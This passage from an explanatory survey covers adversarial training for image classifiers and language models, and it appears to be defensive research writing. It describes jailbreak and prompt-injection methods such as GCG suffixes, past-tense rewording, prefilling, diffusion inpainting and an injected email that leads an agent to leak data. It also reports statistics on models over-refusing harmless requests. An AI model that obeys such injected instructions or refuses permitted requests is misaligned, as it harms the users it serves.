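The table applies these formulas to a network with 267 million parameters, the size of the largest network Wang and colleagues used. The best FID available to Bartoldson and colleagues was 1.65, and perfect images would have an FID of 0. The predictions are for accuracy under PGD with a margin loss, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

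| Training images | FID 6.79 | FID 1.65 | FID 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60.8% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| 100 million | 65.0% | 70.8% | 74.3% |
| 1 billion | 67.5% | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| Unlimited | 71.0% | 78.9% | 85.0% |

Ten million images at an FID of 1.65 help as much as 100 million at 6.79. Adding images also helps more when their quality is higher, since going from 10 million to 100 million adds 4.2 points at the worst quality in the table and 7.5 at the best. No number of images at an FID of 6.79 would help as much as 1 billion at 1.65.

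The formulas also show how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the network and the data. When image quality is high, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues used too large a network and too few images. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack.

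Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had 366 million parameters. They trained it on 500 million generated images, 300 million of them distinct, mixed with one real image for every seven generated ones. The table compares it with the earlier results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Source | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
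| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The networks and the length of training also changed from row to row, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the images. The last result was a record in 2024, and later entries on RobustBench may have passed it. That 2024 result is about 20 points above the average Bunzel calculated in 2026 for the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models at this budget.

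### What the scaling laws predict

With an unlimited network and unlimited perfect images, only the constant 0.48 remains in the formula, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. With images at an FID of 1.65, the limit is 84%. Accuracy would approach either limit slowly. At 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 7,000 times the training computation of the record network, the formula predicts 80% with images of nearly the best quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

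These predictions assume that the formula, which was fitted using training sets of at most 100 million images, holds far beyond the experiments. A different formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same kind of data puts the ceiling at 87% instead of 90%. At 10²⁵ operations, their three approaches give accuracies from 79% to 88%. The predictions also assume a straight-line conversion from loss to accuracy, which can't hold everywhere because it would give 126% accuracy at zero loss.

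The law also depends on FID capturing what makes an image useful for robustness, and the comparison of StyleGAN2 with DDPM suggests that it does so only roughly. The main formula fitted poorly when the lowest-quality dataset was included. Finally, the law describes one family of networks, trained in one way on one dataset, and a better training method could change its constants. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, trains classifiers to align their internal features with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent gains beyond those from the diffusion model's images.

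### Attacked images that people misread

Part of the predicted ceiling may come from the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their research group the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network got wrong. They assumed that people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, which put average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for perfect images.

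They judged 727 of the images invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. For 39% of these, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One attacked horse, for instance, looked like a different animal. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. A budget of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve the true label, at least when the attack targets a very robust network.

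The match between human accuracy and the ceiling is not conclusive, because people also misread some of the unattacked versions, the attack targeted the network rather than people, and the alternative formula gives a lower ceiling. The finding that some images change class is better supported, and such changes affect training too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training image of a horse that looks partly like a dog after ten steps of PGD. Generating more images does not prevent this kind of label noise.

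### Cost and larger images

Each adversarial update in these experiments takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and training the record network took over 10²¹ operations. Generating 50 million images at 20 denoising steps each adds at least a billion passes through the diffusion model, although developers can reuse the images for many networks.

The generator's training data also matter. On TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 of ImageNet's classes, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40% with a million images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone. A generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. Most of that gain probably comes from the additional real photographs the generator was trained on, so results like this don't show how much generated images help a developer who has only a small dataset.

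On full-size ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy at 4/255 only from 44.44% to 45.30% by adding five million generated images, whereas a million had added over six points on CIFAR-10. ImageNet already has more than a million training images, so the generated set was only about four times as large as the real one, compared with 20 times for CIFAR-10. Larger images are also harder to generate well. Newer diffusion models might do better, but we can't tell from the CIFAR-10 scaling laws, which nobody fitted to images of that size. Real photographs did help on ImageNet when Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on a billion of them.

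## How is adversarial training data made for language models?

An attack on an image can change each pixel value slightly, but an attack on text has to swap whole tokens in the prompt, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nobody can try every combination, because 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10⁹⁰ different strings.

The aim of training is different too, since a chatbot should avoid harmful answers whatever the prompt. A small ball around a harmful request can't contain all its rewordings, because a translation can replace every token without changing what the user wants. Changing one word can also turn a software question such as "How do I kill this process?" into a question about murder. A limit on the number of changed tokens would therefore exclude many real attacks and include many harmless requests.

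### The loss

Most adversarial training methods for language models use a version of the loss that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*, which also provides a standard set of harmful requests for testing. Write x̂ for a harmful request after the attack, a for a harmful answer to it, and r for a refusal. Let (x, y) be an ordinary prompt and a good answer. Training minimises the average of

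log p(a | x̂) − log p(r | x̂) − log p(y | x).

The first term, the "away" loss, makes the harmful answer less likely, and the second, the "toward" loss, makes the refusal more likely. The third keeps the model useful, because without it the model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything. The attack chooses x̂ to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. It therefore targets a particular wrong output, whereas PGD usually just pushes an image classifier away from the right one.

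The away loss has no lower limit. Halving the probability of the harmful answer always reduces the loss by 0.69, even if that probability is one in a billion. Mazeika and colleagues instead use −log(1 − p(a | x̂)), which can't fall below zero. But the probability of a long answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If 20 tokens each have a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million, and this loss is already practically zero. That may be why it gave a worse balance of robustness and usefulness when Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*.

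### Optimised token strings

R2D2, the training method in *HarmBench*, uses prompts from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that adds a string of tokens to a request. GCG uses gradients to find promising token swaps and keeps those that make the harmful answer more likely. The resulting strings are often gibberish. Computing one string takes about 20 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is too slow to repeat from scratch at every update.

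R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each update, it draws eight of them, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains the model on the results. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Training for 500 updates took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as those that use another language model to rewrite the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that robustness to a wide range of attacks may require training on several kinds of attack.

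Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model had also overfitted to the grammar of its training data, in which the harmful requests were mostly commands. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. Common tests of knowledge had not revealed the problem because their questions lack the formatting that marks a chat.

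### Perturbed embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method Xhonneux and colleagues propose, attacks these numbers instead of the text. It adds a perturbation δᵢ to each embedding, with a Euclidean length of at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's, and improves it over ten steps of

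δ ← δ + α · sign( ∇ log p(a | x + δ) ).

This is similar to PGD on images. The perturbed embeddings don't correspond to real tokens, so no user could type them. The method works only if resistance to them carries over to real prompts.

There is some evidence that training on embedding attacks also protects against GCG. Fine-tuning Gemma, a small model, without the perturbations did not make it more robust, so the gain depends on the attack. Across models, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what one would expect from only four models, so the correlation is weak evidence that embedding attacks can replace GCG in testing.

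Generating an adversarial example takes 20 forward and backward passes with CAT and about 2,570 with R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that CAT uses at least 299 times less computation over a whole training run. Their estimate assumes 2,000 R2D2 updates, four times as many as *HarmBench* describes, so the true factor may be smaller.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness. It compares the model with its original version, p₀, through

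h = log( p(r | x + δ) / p₀(r | x) ) − log( p(a | x + δ) / p₀(a | x) ),

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². The quantity h grows as training shifts probability from the harmful answer to the refusal. Once h reaches 1/(2β), the loss is zero and training has no reason to push further, which avoids the problem of an away loss without a limit. A CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, resisted GCG and two other attacks on all 40 test requests.

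### Perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea deeper inside the network, to its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Later layers represent a prompt more abstractly, so one perturbation there might stand in for many wordings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. They perturb activations only at the prompt's tokens, not at the answer's.

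Sheshadri and colleagues used language models to write all their harmful training data. One model wrote the requests, a second answered them helpfully, and a third refused them. To keep the requests varied, the researchers grouped them by similarity and took one from each group.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the attack succeeds.

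| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training without perturbations | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| With perturbed embeddings and activations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement against prefilling and GCG, but it made the model slightly more vulnerable to PAIR. The perturbations helped against all three attacks but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.5 points. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that jailbroke the model.

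In experiments on Llama 2, their method used over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Counting passes therefore greatly exaggerates the practical saving, and probably does so for CAT too.

### A gap in the past tense

R2D2, CAT and LAT all start their search from a fixed list of requests, which leaves them exposed to rewordings not on the list. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts each. They counted the attack on a request as successful if any attempt got a harmful answer.

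The success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3 8B was more resistant, at 27%. R2D2 was the least resistant despite its adversarial training, with a rise from 23% to 98%. These models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The rates also depend on the judge. For GPT-4o, the rate was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge but 65% with Llama 3. Questions about the future also avoid a direct request, but they worked less well, at 61% under the GPT-4 judge.

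Once the researchers knew about the gap, they closed it easily by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests. They tested the model on 50 other requests. The table also shows the share of borderline but harmless requests that each version of the model refused.

| Refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
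|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The extra data reduced the approximation error, but someone has to notice the gap before adding data to fix it. Too many refusals in the mixture also make the model much less useful.

### Prompts written by people and by models

Real users supply rewordings that researchers might not think of. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a dataset, WildJailbreak, built from tactics in two large public collections of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 extracted 105,000 instances of jailbreak tactics from about 17,000 harmful prompts, and these instances fell into 5,700 groups. A language model then rewrote plain harmful requests using random combinations of these tactics. Two filters removed prompts that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful content.

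*WildTeaming at Scale* describes a dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses, in four types: harmful requests stated plainly, harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics, and harmless requests that resemble each of these. The harmless requests teach the model that a suspicious style alone isn't a reason to refuse. Developers can use such data for ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises −log p(response | prompt) and needs no attack during training. In the paper's experiments, training on plain requests alone improved safety on disguised ones and vice versa, but training on both gave the most robust model.

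*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) generates attack prompts without needing an existing collection of them, although people write a few examples of each style of attack to guide it. It keeps the prompts in a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack. At each step, a language model takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it to fit another. A second model compares the target model's answers to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the prompt that got the more harmful answer is kept in the cell. A successful prompt about one kind of harm can therefore become the starting point for an attack about another.

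Like the entropy term in adversarial distributional training, the grid keeps the examples varied, because each cell must hold a different kind of prompt. After 2,000 steps against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid worked. Samvelyan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on such prompts made models more resistant both to unseen attacks and to another round of Rainbow Teaming. People still choose the categories, so the grid may miss a style that nobody listed.

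### Perturbing paraphrases

A written prompt covers a single point in the space of embeddings, and CAT covers a small ball around a plain request. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) combine them in *MixAT*, by placing the ball around a paraphrase. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a request x, their training attack can reach

{ x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

A language model paraphrases the requests using 40 persuasion strategies from an earlier attack called PAP. Training perturbs the paraphrases in half of the batches and the plain requests in the other half. A variant called DualAT also trains on both paraphrases and plain requests, but perturbs only the plain requests.

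The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, an open model with little safety training. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one attack in the test succeeded. The fifth column shows how many of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest the model answered. XSTest checks for excessive refusals by using alarming words in harmless questions. The costs are estimates for GPU time and paraphrases.

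| Training | Any attack | GCG | PAP paraphrases | Harmless requests answered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 67.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| DualAT | 22.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 47.2% | – |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
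| MixAT with GCG strings | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.4% | $80 |

Training on one kind of attack left the model open to others. R2D2 stopped GCG completely but failed against paraphrases, while training on paraphrases alone protected against paraphrases but not GCG. Training on a combination of attacks removed most of this weakness. It is less clear whether the perturbation should be applied to the paraphrase itself. MixAT, which does this, beat DualAT by only three requests in a test of 40. On Llama 3 8B, it led by five requests, with at least one attack succeeding on 25.0% of requests for MixAT and 37.5% for DualAT.

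When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks against the original Llama 3 8B instead of the version being trained, the any-attack rate rose from 25.0% to 52.5%. Generating a fixed set of attacks in advance therefore loses much of the benefit of adversarial training, even when the set is varied.

### Starting from the harmful answer

All these methods start with a request and look for a version that gets a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues work backwards in distributional adversarial training (DAT). They fix a harmful answer y and ask which prompts would naturally lead to it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt x given the answer is

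q(x | y) = q(x) · q(y | x) / q(y).

A prompt therefore gets a high probability if people are likely to write it and it is likely to produce the answer. Suppose three prompts have frequencies of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and produce the answer with probabilities of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.9. Their shares of q(x | y) are about 6%, 31% and 63%. An optimised string of gibberish that always produces the answer would get practically no share if people wrote it once in a trillion prompts. DAT covers such strings by perturbing embeddings instead.

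Ordinary language models generate text from left to right, which makes it easy to sample an answer for a given prompt but hard to sample a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so a developer can supply the answer and have the model fill in the prompt. This is called inpainting. Hu and colleagues do this with LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, without training it further.

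For each harmful behaviour in the *HarmBench* training set, they sample 1,000 prompts. They give each prompt to the model they want to protect, have another language model score the harmfulness of its answer, and keep the 16 best. This leaves 1,600 prompts in total. Training then minimises

E[ max over δ of ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ) ) ] + λ · KL,

where x is a generated prompt and r a refusal. The part inside the maximum is the away and toward loss from CAT, and in practice the two terms have separate weights. The KL term penalises changes to the original model's predictions in ordinary conversations. The perturbation δ has no effective limit on its size, so the number of attack steps, 20 for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B, controls its strength.

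### What does the 2Mε bound cover?

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts can approximate training on the true distribution of harmful prompts. Let ℓ be the robust loss, which is the loss under the worst perturbation, and suppose that it always lies between −M and M. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The fidelity assumption is that, averaged over harmful answers, the total variation distance between the true prompts q(x | y) and the generated ones p_diff(x | y) is at most ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) Then

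| R_pop − R_diff | ≤ 2Mε,

where R_pop and R_diff are the average robust losses on true and generated prompts.

The proof starts with a fixed answer y. Changing the distribution of prompts can then change the average of a loss between −M and M by at most 2M times the total variation distance. Averaging over answers replaces that distance with ε, so the two risks differ by at most 2Mε. If M = 5 and ε = 0.1, they differ by at most 1.

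The bound does not justify the method as Hu and colleagues use it, because it doesn't account for the filter. Even if the generator were perfect (ε = 0), keeping the most effective 16 of 1,000 prompts would leave a distribution that covers roughly 1.6% of the original probability. Its total variation distance from the true distribution would be about 0.984, giving a bound of 1.97M. Two averages of a loss between −M and M can't differ by more than 2M, so the bound is almost uninformative.

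The other assumptions are also doubtful, so the case for DAT rests on its experiments. Nobody has measured ε for LLaDA. The away loss has no lower limit, so M exists only if the developer clips the loss. Hu and colleagues removed CAT's loss cut-offs because robustness improved without them. The bound also averages over all harmful answers, weighted by how often they occur, whereas training uses one set of answers from a benchmark.

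### Was the test too similar to the training data?

Hu and colleagues tested models on 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The table shows attack success rates and the compliance rate on XSTest. "Random edits" means trying 1,000 versions of each request, with scrambled words, altered capitals and similar changes. "Resampling" means drawing 1,000 answers to the unchanged request. The inpainting attack uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model.

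| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Resampling | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
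| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

At least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests to the DAT version of Llama 3 8B and 77% of requests to the MixAT version. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 18% and 75%. These differences come entirely from the inpainting attack, which uses the same kind of generator as DAT's training data. Without inpainting, the any-attack rate on Llama 3 8B would be at most 10% for MixAT, the sum of its other four rates, and at least 8% for DAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, it would be at most 7% for MixAT and at least 5% for DAT. The other four attacks therefore provide no evidence that DAT is more robust than MixAT.

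In their own tests, Dékány and colleagues report any-attack rates of 15% and 5% for MixAT with GCG strings on the same two models. Their seven tests included human-written jailbreaks and paraphrases but not inpainting, and that omission explains most of the difference from 77% and 75%.

The inpainting attack reveals a real weakness in the earlier defences. It needs no gradients from the target model, and Hu and colleagues found that prompts made against one model transferred to five others much better than GCG strings or random edits did. A defence that fails on three quarters of requests under this attack isn't secure. DAT also had to generalise to some extent, because its training and test requests came from different benchmarks.

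It is unclear whether DAT helps against natural rewordings in general or mainly against those that diffusion models tend to produce. Hu and colleagues motivate the method with past-tense and translated prompts, but their attacks include neither. Testing DAT on these, or on prompts from people or an unrelated generator, would be a much better check of the claim that it closes the gap between its training data and natural language.

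### What the generated prompts contribute

Training on the generated prompts without perturbing their embeddings reduced inpainting success on Llama 3 8B to 23%, lower than full DAT did. But random edits then succeeded on 88% of requests, so the any-attack rate was also 88%. CAT, which stops random edits but not inpainting, has the same any-attack rate. Generated prompts and perturbed embeddings thus protect against different attacks, as one would expect if they address different errors.

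Raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 also helped, cutting inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. This is lower than the 32% in the main results, possibly because this model was more inclined to refuse, with an XSTest score of about 40%. Hu and colleagues take the trend as support for their theorem, but the theorem concerns the quality of the generator, which didn't change. More samples make the average over generated prompts more accurate.

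In another experiment, they trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, and compared them at equal compliance. The first resisted inpainting on 78% of requests and the second on 39%. Training on just one effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, so using more prompts didn't make up for choosing less effective ones.

Hu and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that training prompts must come from the natural distribution of harmful requests, because both sets of prompts came from the same generator and differed in how well they worked on the target model. Many of the least effective prompts may have been incoherent or off topic. To isolate the value of natural wording, one would have to compare generated prompts with equally effective gibberish strings.

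### Refusing harmless requests

DAT reduced Llama 3 8B's compliance on XSTest from 66.0% to 46.4%, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 74.8% to 46.4%. Other adversarial training methods reduced Llama 3 8B's compliance by a similar amount, but on Qwen2.5-14B the DAT model complied less often than the CAT model. The drop doesn't show up on knowledge tests such as MMLU, where Llama 3 8B scored 63.8% before DAT and 63.9% after.

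The true drop in compliance may be larger. Dékány and colleagues measured 98.0% compliance for the original Llama 3 8B, while Hu and colleagues report 66.0%, so the two groups evidently scored the test differently. Yet their figures for the model trained with MixAT and GCG strings are close, at 47.6% and 45.6% respectively. Compliance therefore fell by about 50 points in Dékány and colleagues' measurements, but by only about 20 in Hu and colleagues'.

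The choice of harmless requests also matters, because a model can answer nearly all of one set and refuse many in another. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their version of Llama 3 8B trained with latent adversarial training (LAT) complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of their harmful ones. When Dékány and colleagues ran the published LAT model on XSTest, it answered 63.6% of the harmless prompts.

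Perturbed embeddings seem to cause much of the over-refusal. Llama 3 8B complied with 84.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest after training on paraphrases alone, but with only 40.0% after MixAT, which also perturbs embeddings. A perturbation may move a harmful request closer to harmless ones with similar wording, so the model learns to refuse those too. But training on paraphrases alone offered little protection, as at least one attack succeeded for 70.0% of harmful requests.

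Developers can adjust the balance after training. MixAT leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to them:

W = W₀ + λAB.

Setting λ = 0 gives the original model, and λ = 1 gives the fully trained one. For Zephyr-7B, values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 led to many more refusals. Including harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in the training data, as WildJailbreak does, addresses the problem more directly.

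In DAT, a larger weight on the KL term keeps the model closer to the original. Hu and colleagues varied this weight and the number of attack steps, and found that DAT resisted inpainting better than CAT and MixAT at every level of compliance they compared. But when they tuned DAT to comply almost as often as the original model, it was only about as robust as the earlier methods. Inpainting succeeded on at least 77% of requests to Llama 3 8B models trained with those earlier methods.

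## Does the robustness hold when attackers adapt?

Most published tests of language-model defences use stored attack prompts or standard attack programs not adapted to the defence. But someone attacking a deployed model can study its defences and keep changing the attack until it works.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set is a list A of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models. Write s(θ, a) = 1 if attack a succeeds against model θ, and 0 if it fails. The fixed test measures

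average of s(θ, a) over a in A.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and searches for attacks after training has ended. What matters then is

max of s(θ, a) over all the attacks that the search can reach.

Training on a surrogate distribution of attacks lowers the average success rate on test attacks that resemble it, but lowers the success rate of the strongest attack only if the training also covers the attacks a new search would find. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a harmful request, and fine-tuning blocks the 990 that resemble its training data. A test set drawn from those 990 gives an attack success rate of zero. But an attacker who tries 100 different wordings at random from the full 1,000 has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten that still work, and an attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer tries.

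The image classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples failed against PGD attacks. Image researchers can now run AutoAttack as a standard check, but no automatic attack on language models is as reliable.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads. For each defence, they chose an attack method and tuned it, using a large computing budget. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

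Three of the 12 defences fine-tune the model on adversarial data. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time when they were adaptive. StruQ, which has the same aim, failed in every case tested. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on every *HarmBench* request.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on attacks computed in advance. They argue from the history of image classifiers that training gives meaningful robustness only if it regenerates its attacks as the model learns, and only against the attacks it searches for. The *MixAT* experiment supports this, since attacks made against the original model doubled the any-attack rate. But Nasr and colleagues did not test R2D2, CAT, MixAT or DAT, so their results don't show how well training with regenerated attacks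 would withstand adaptive attacks.

People were still better attackers than programs. In a competition with over 500 participants, people defeated every defence they faced. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%.

The study shows that these defences can be broken, but it doesn't measure how difficult that would be for a real attacker, who may have less computing power and feedback. The benchmarks also differ between defences, so the success rates can't be used to rank them.

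### Fine-tuning Gemini on successful attacks

Google DeepMind used adversarial fine-tuning in a commercial model, Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the threat, in which a user asks the model to summarise an email and the model follows an instruction hidden in it, for example by sending the user's passport number to the attacker.

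They built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and has access to invented private information.
2. Automated attacks produced injections that worked on the model, and another model rewrote these into thousands of new ones in different styles and scenarios.
3. They produced a safe answer to each injection by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only answers that carried out the user's request and ignored the injected one.

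Fine-tuning on the answers the model gave when warned teaches it to behave the same way without the warning. Because the model wrote these answers itself, they stay close to its usual style, which reduces the risk of damaging its other abilities. The team also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and so needs no example answers to imitate.

On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team then ran the attacks from scratch against each model. In the table, TAP and Actor-Critic write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random tokens. The fine-tuning data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

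| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average, and some of the protection carried over to the unfamiliar calendar tool. However, the best attack there still worked 94.6% of the time, which could not have been predicted from the 18% on the fixed set. The model resisted attacks made of random tokens far better than those written in ordinary sentences, much as R2D2 did. The gains may also overstate the protection against new methods, because Shi and colleagues used the same attack algorithms in training and testing. Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways, so the fine-tuning can't account for every difference between the columns.

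Adversarial training did not consistently make attacks on Gemini more expensive. An effective injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to find. For the calendar tool, TAP found its best injection after 4,320 queries to Gemini 2.0 and after only 2,160 to the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. For email, TAP used a similar number of queries on both models, but its success rate on Gemini 2.5 was about half that on Gemini 2.0.

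Adding the warning to the prompt helped more than fine-tuning did. In the calendar scenario, TAP's success rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with the warning. But the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, so it gets in the way when a user wants the model to share some. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning is also well suited to their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one tool call.

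The fine-tuning did not noticeably affect general usefulness. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences.

Adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger. In a third of the comparisons on Gemini 2.0, injections optimised without the defence worked better than those optimised against it. Shi and colleagues compare this to gradient masking in image classifiers. A good evaluation therefore needs non-adaptive attacks as well as adaptive ones.

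### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI repeats the cycle of attack and retraining after releasing a product. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this process for an agent that reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. A language model is trained as the attacker, using reinforcement learning that rewards successful injections. Before settling on an injection, the attacker can try it in a simulator, see the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise it. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so access to it should help OpenAI find weaknesses before they do.

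When the attacker finds a new type of injection, OpenAI trains the agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently work. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the prompt. One injection made the agent send the user's resignation to their boss instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. After this round of attacks, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users, but it did not publish attack success rates from before or after the retraining, or any costs.

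OpenAI has since extended the approach in *GPT‑Red*, which describes an attacking model used to train GPT-5.6. The paper reports that earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's injections and that GPT-5.6 is much more robust. It also calls common robustness tests saturated, meaning that OpenAI's newest models score too well for the tests to distinguish them. Because GPT-5.6 trained against GPT-Red, success against that attacker alone would be weak evidence of robustness to others.

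OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which can reveal whether an old weakness has returned, and with its newest automated attackers, which can find weaknesses that the old prompts miss. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

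Anthropic also trains separate models to detect jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules might permit explaining school chemistry and forbid helping someone obtain restricted chemicals.

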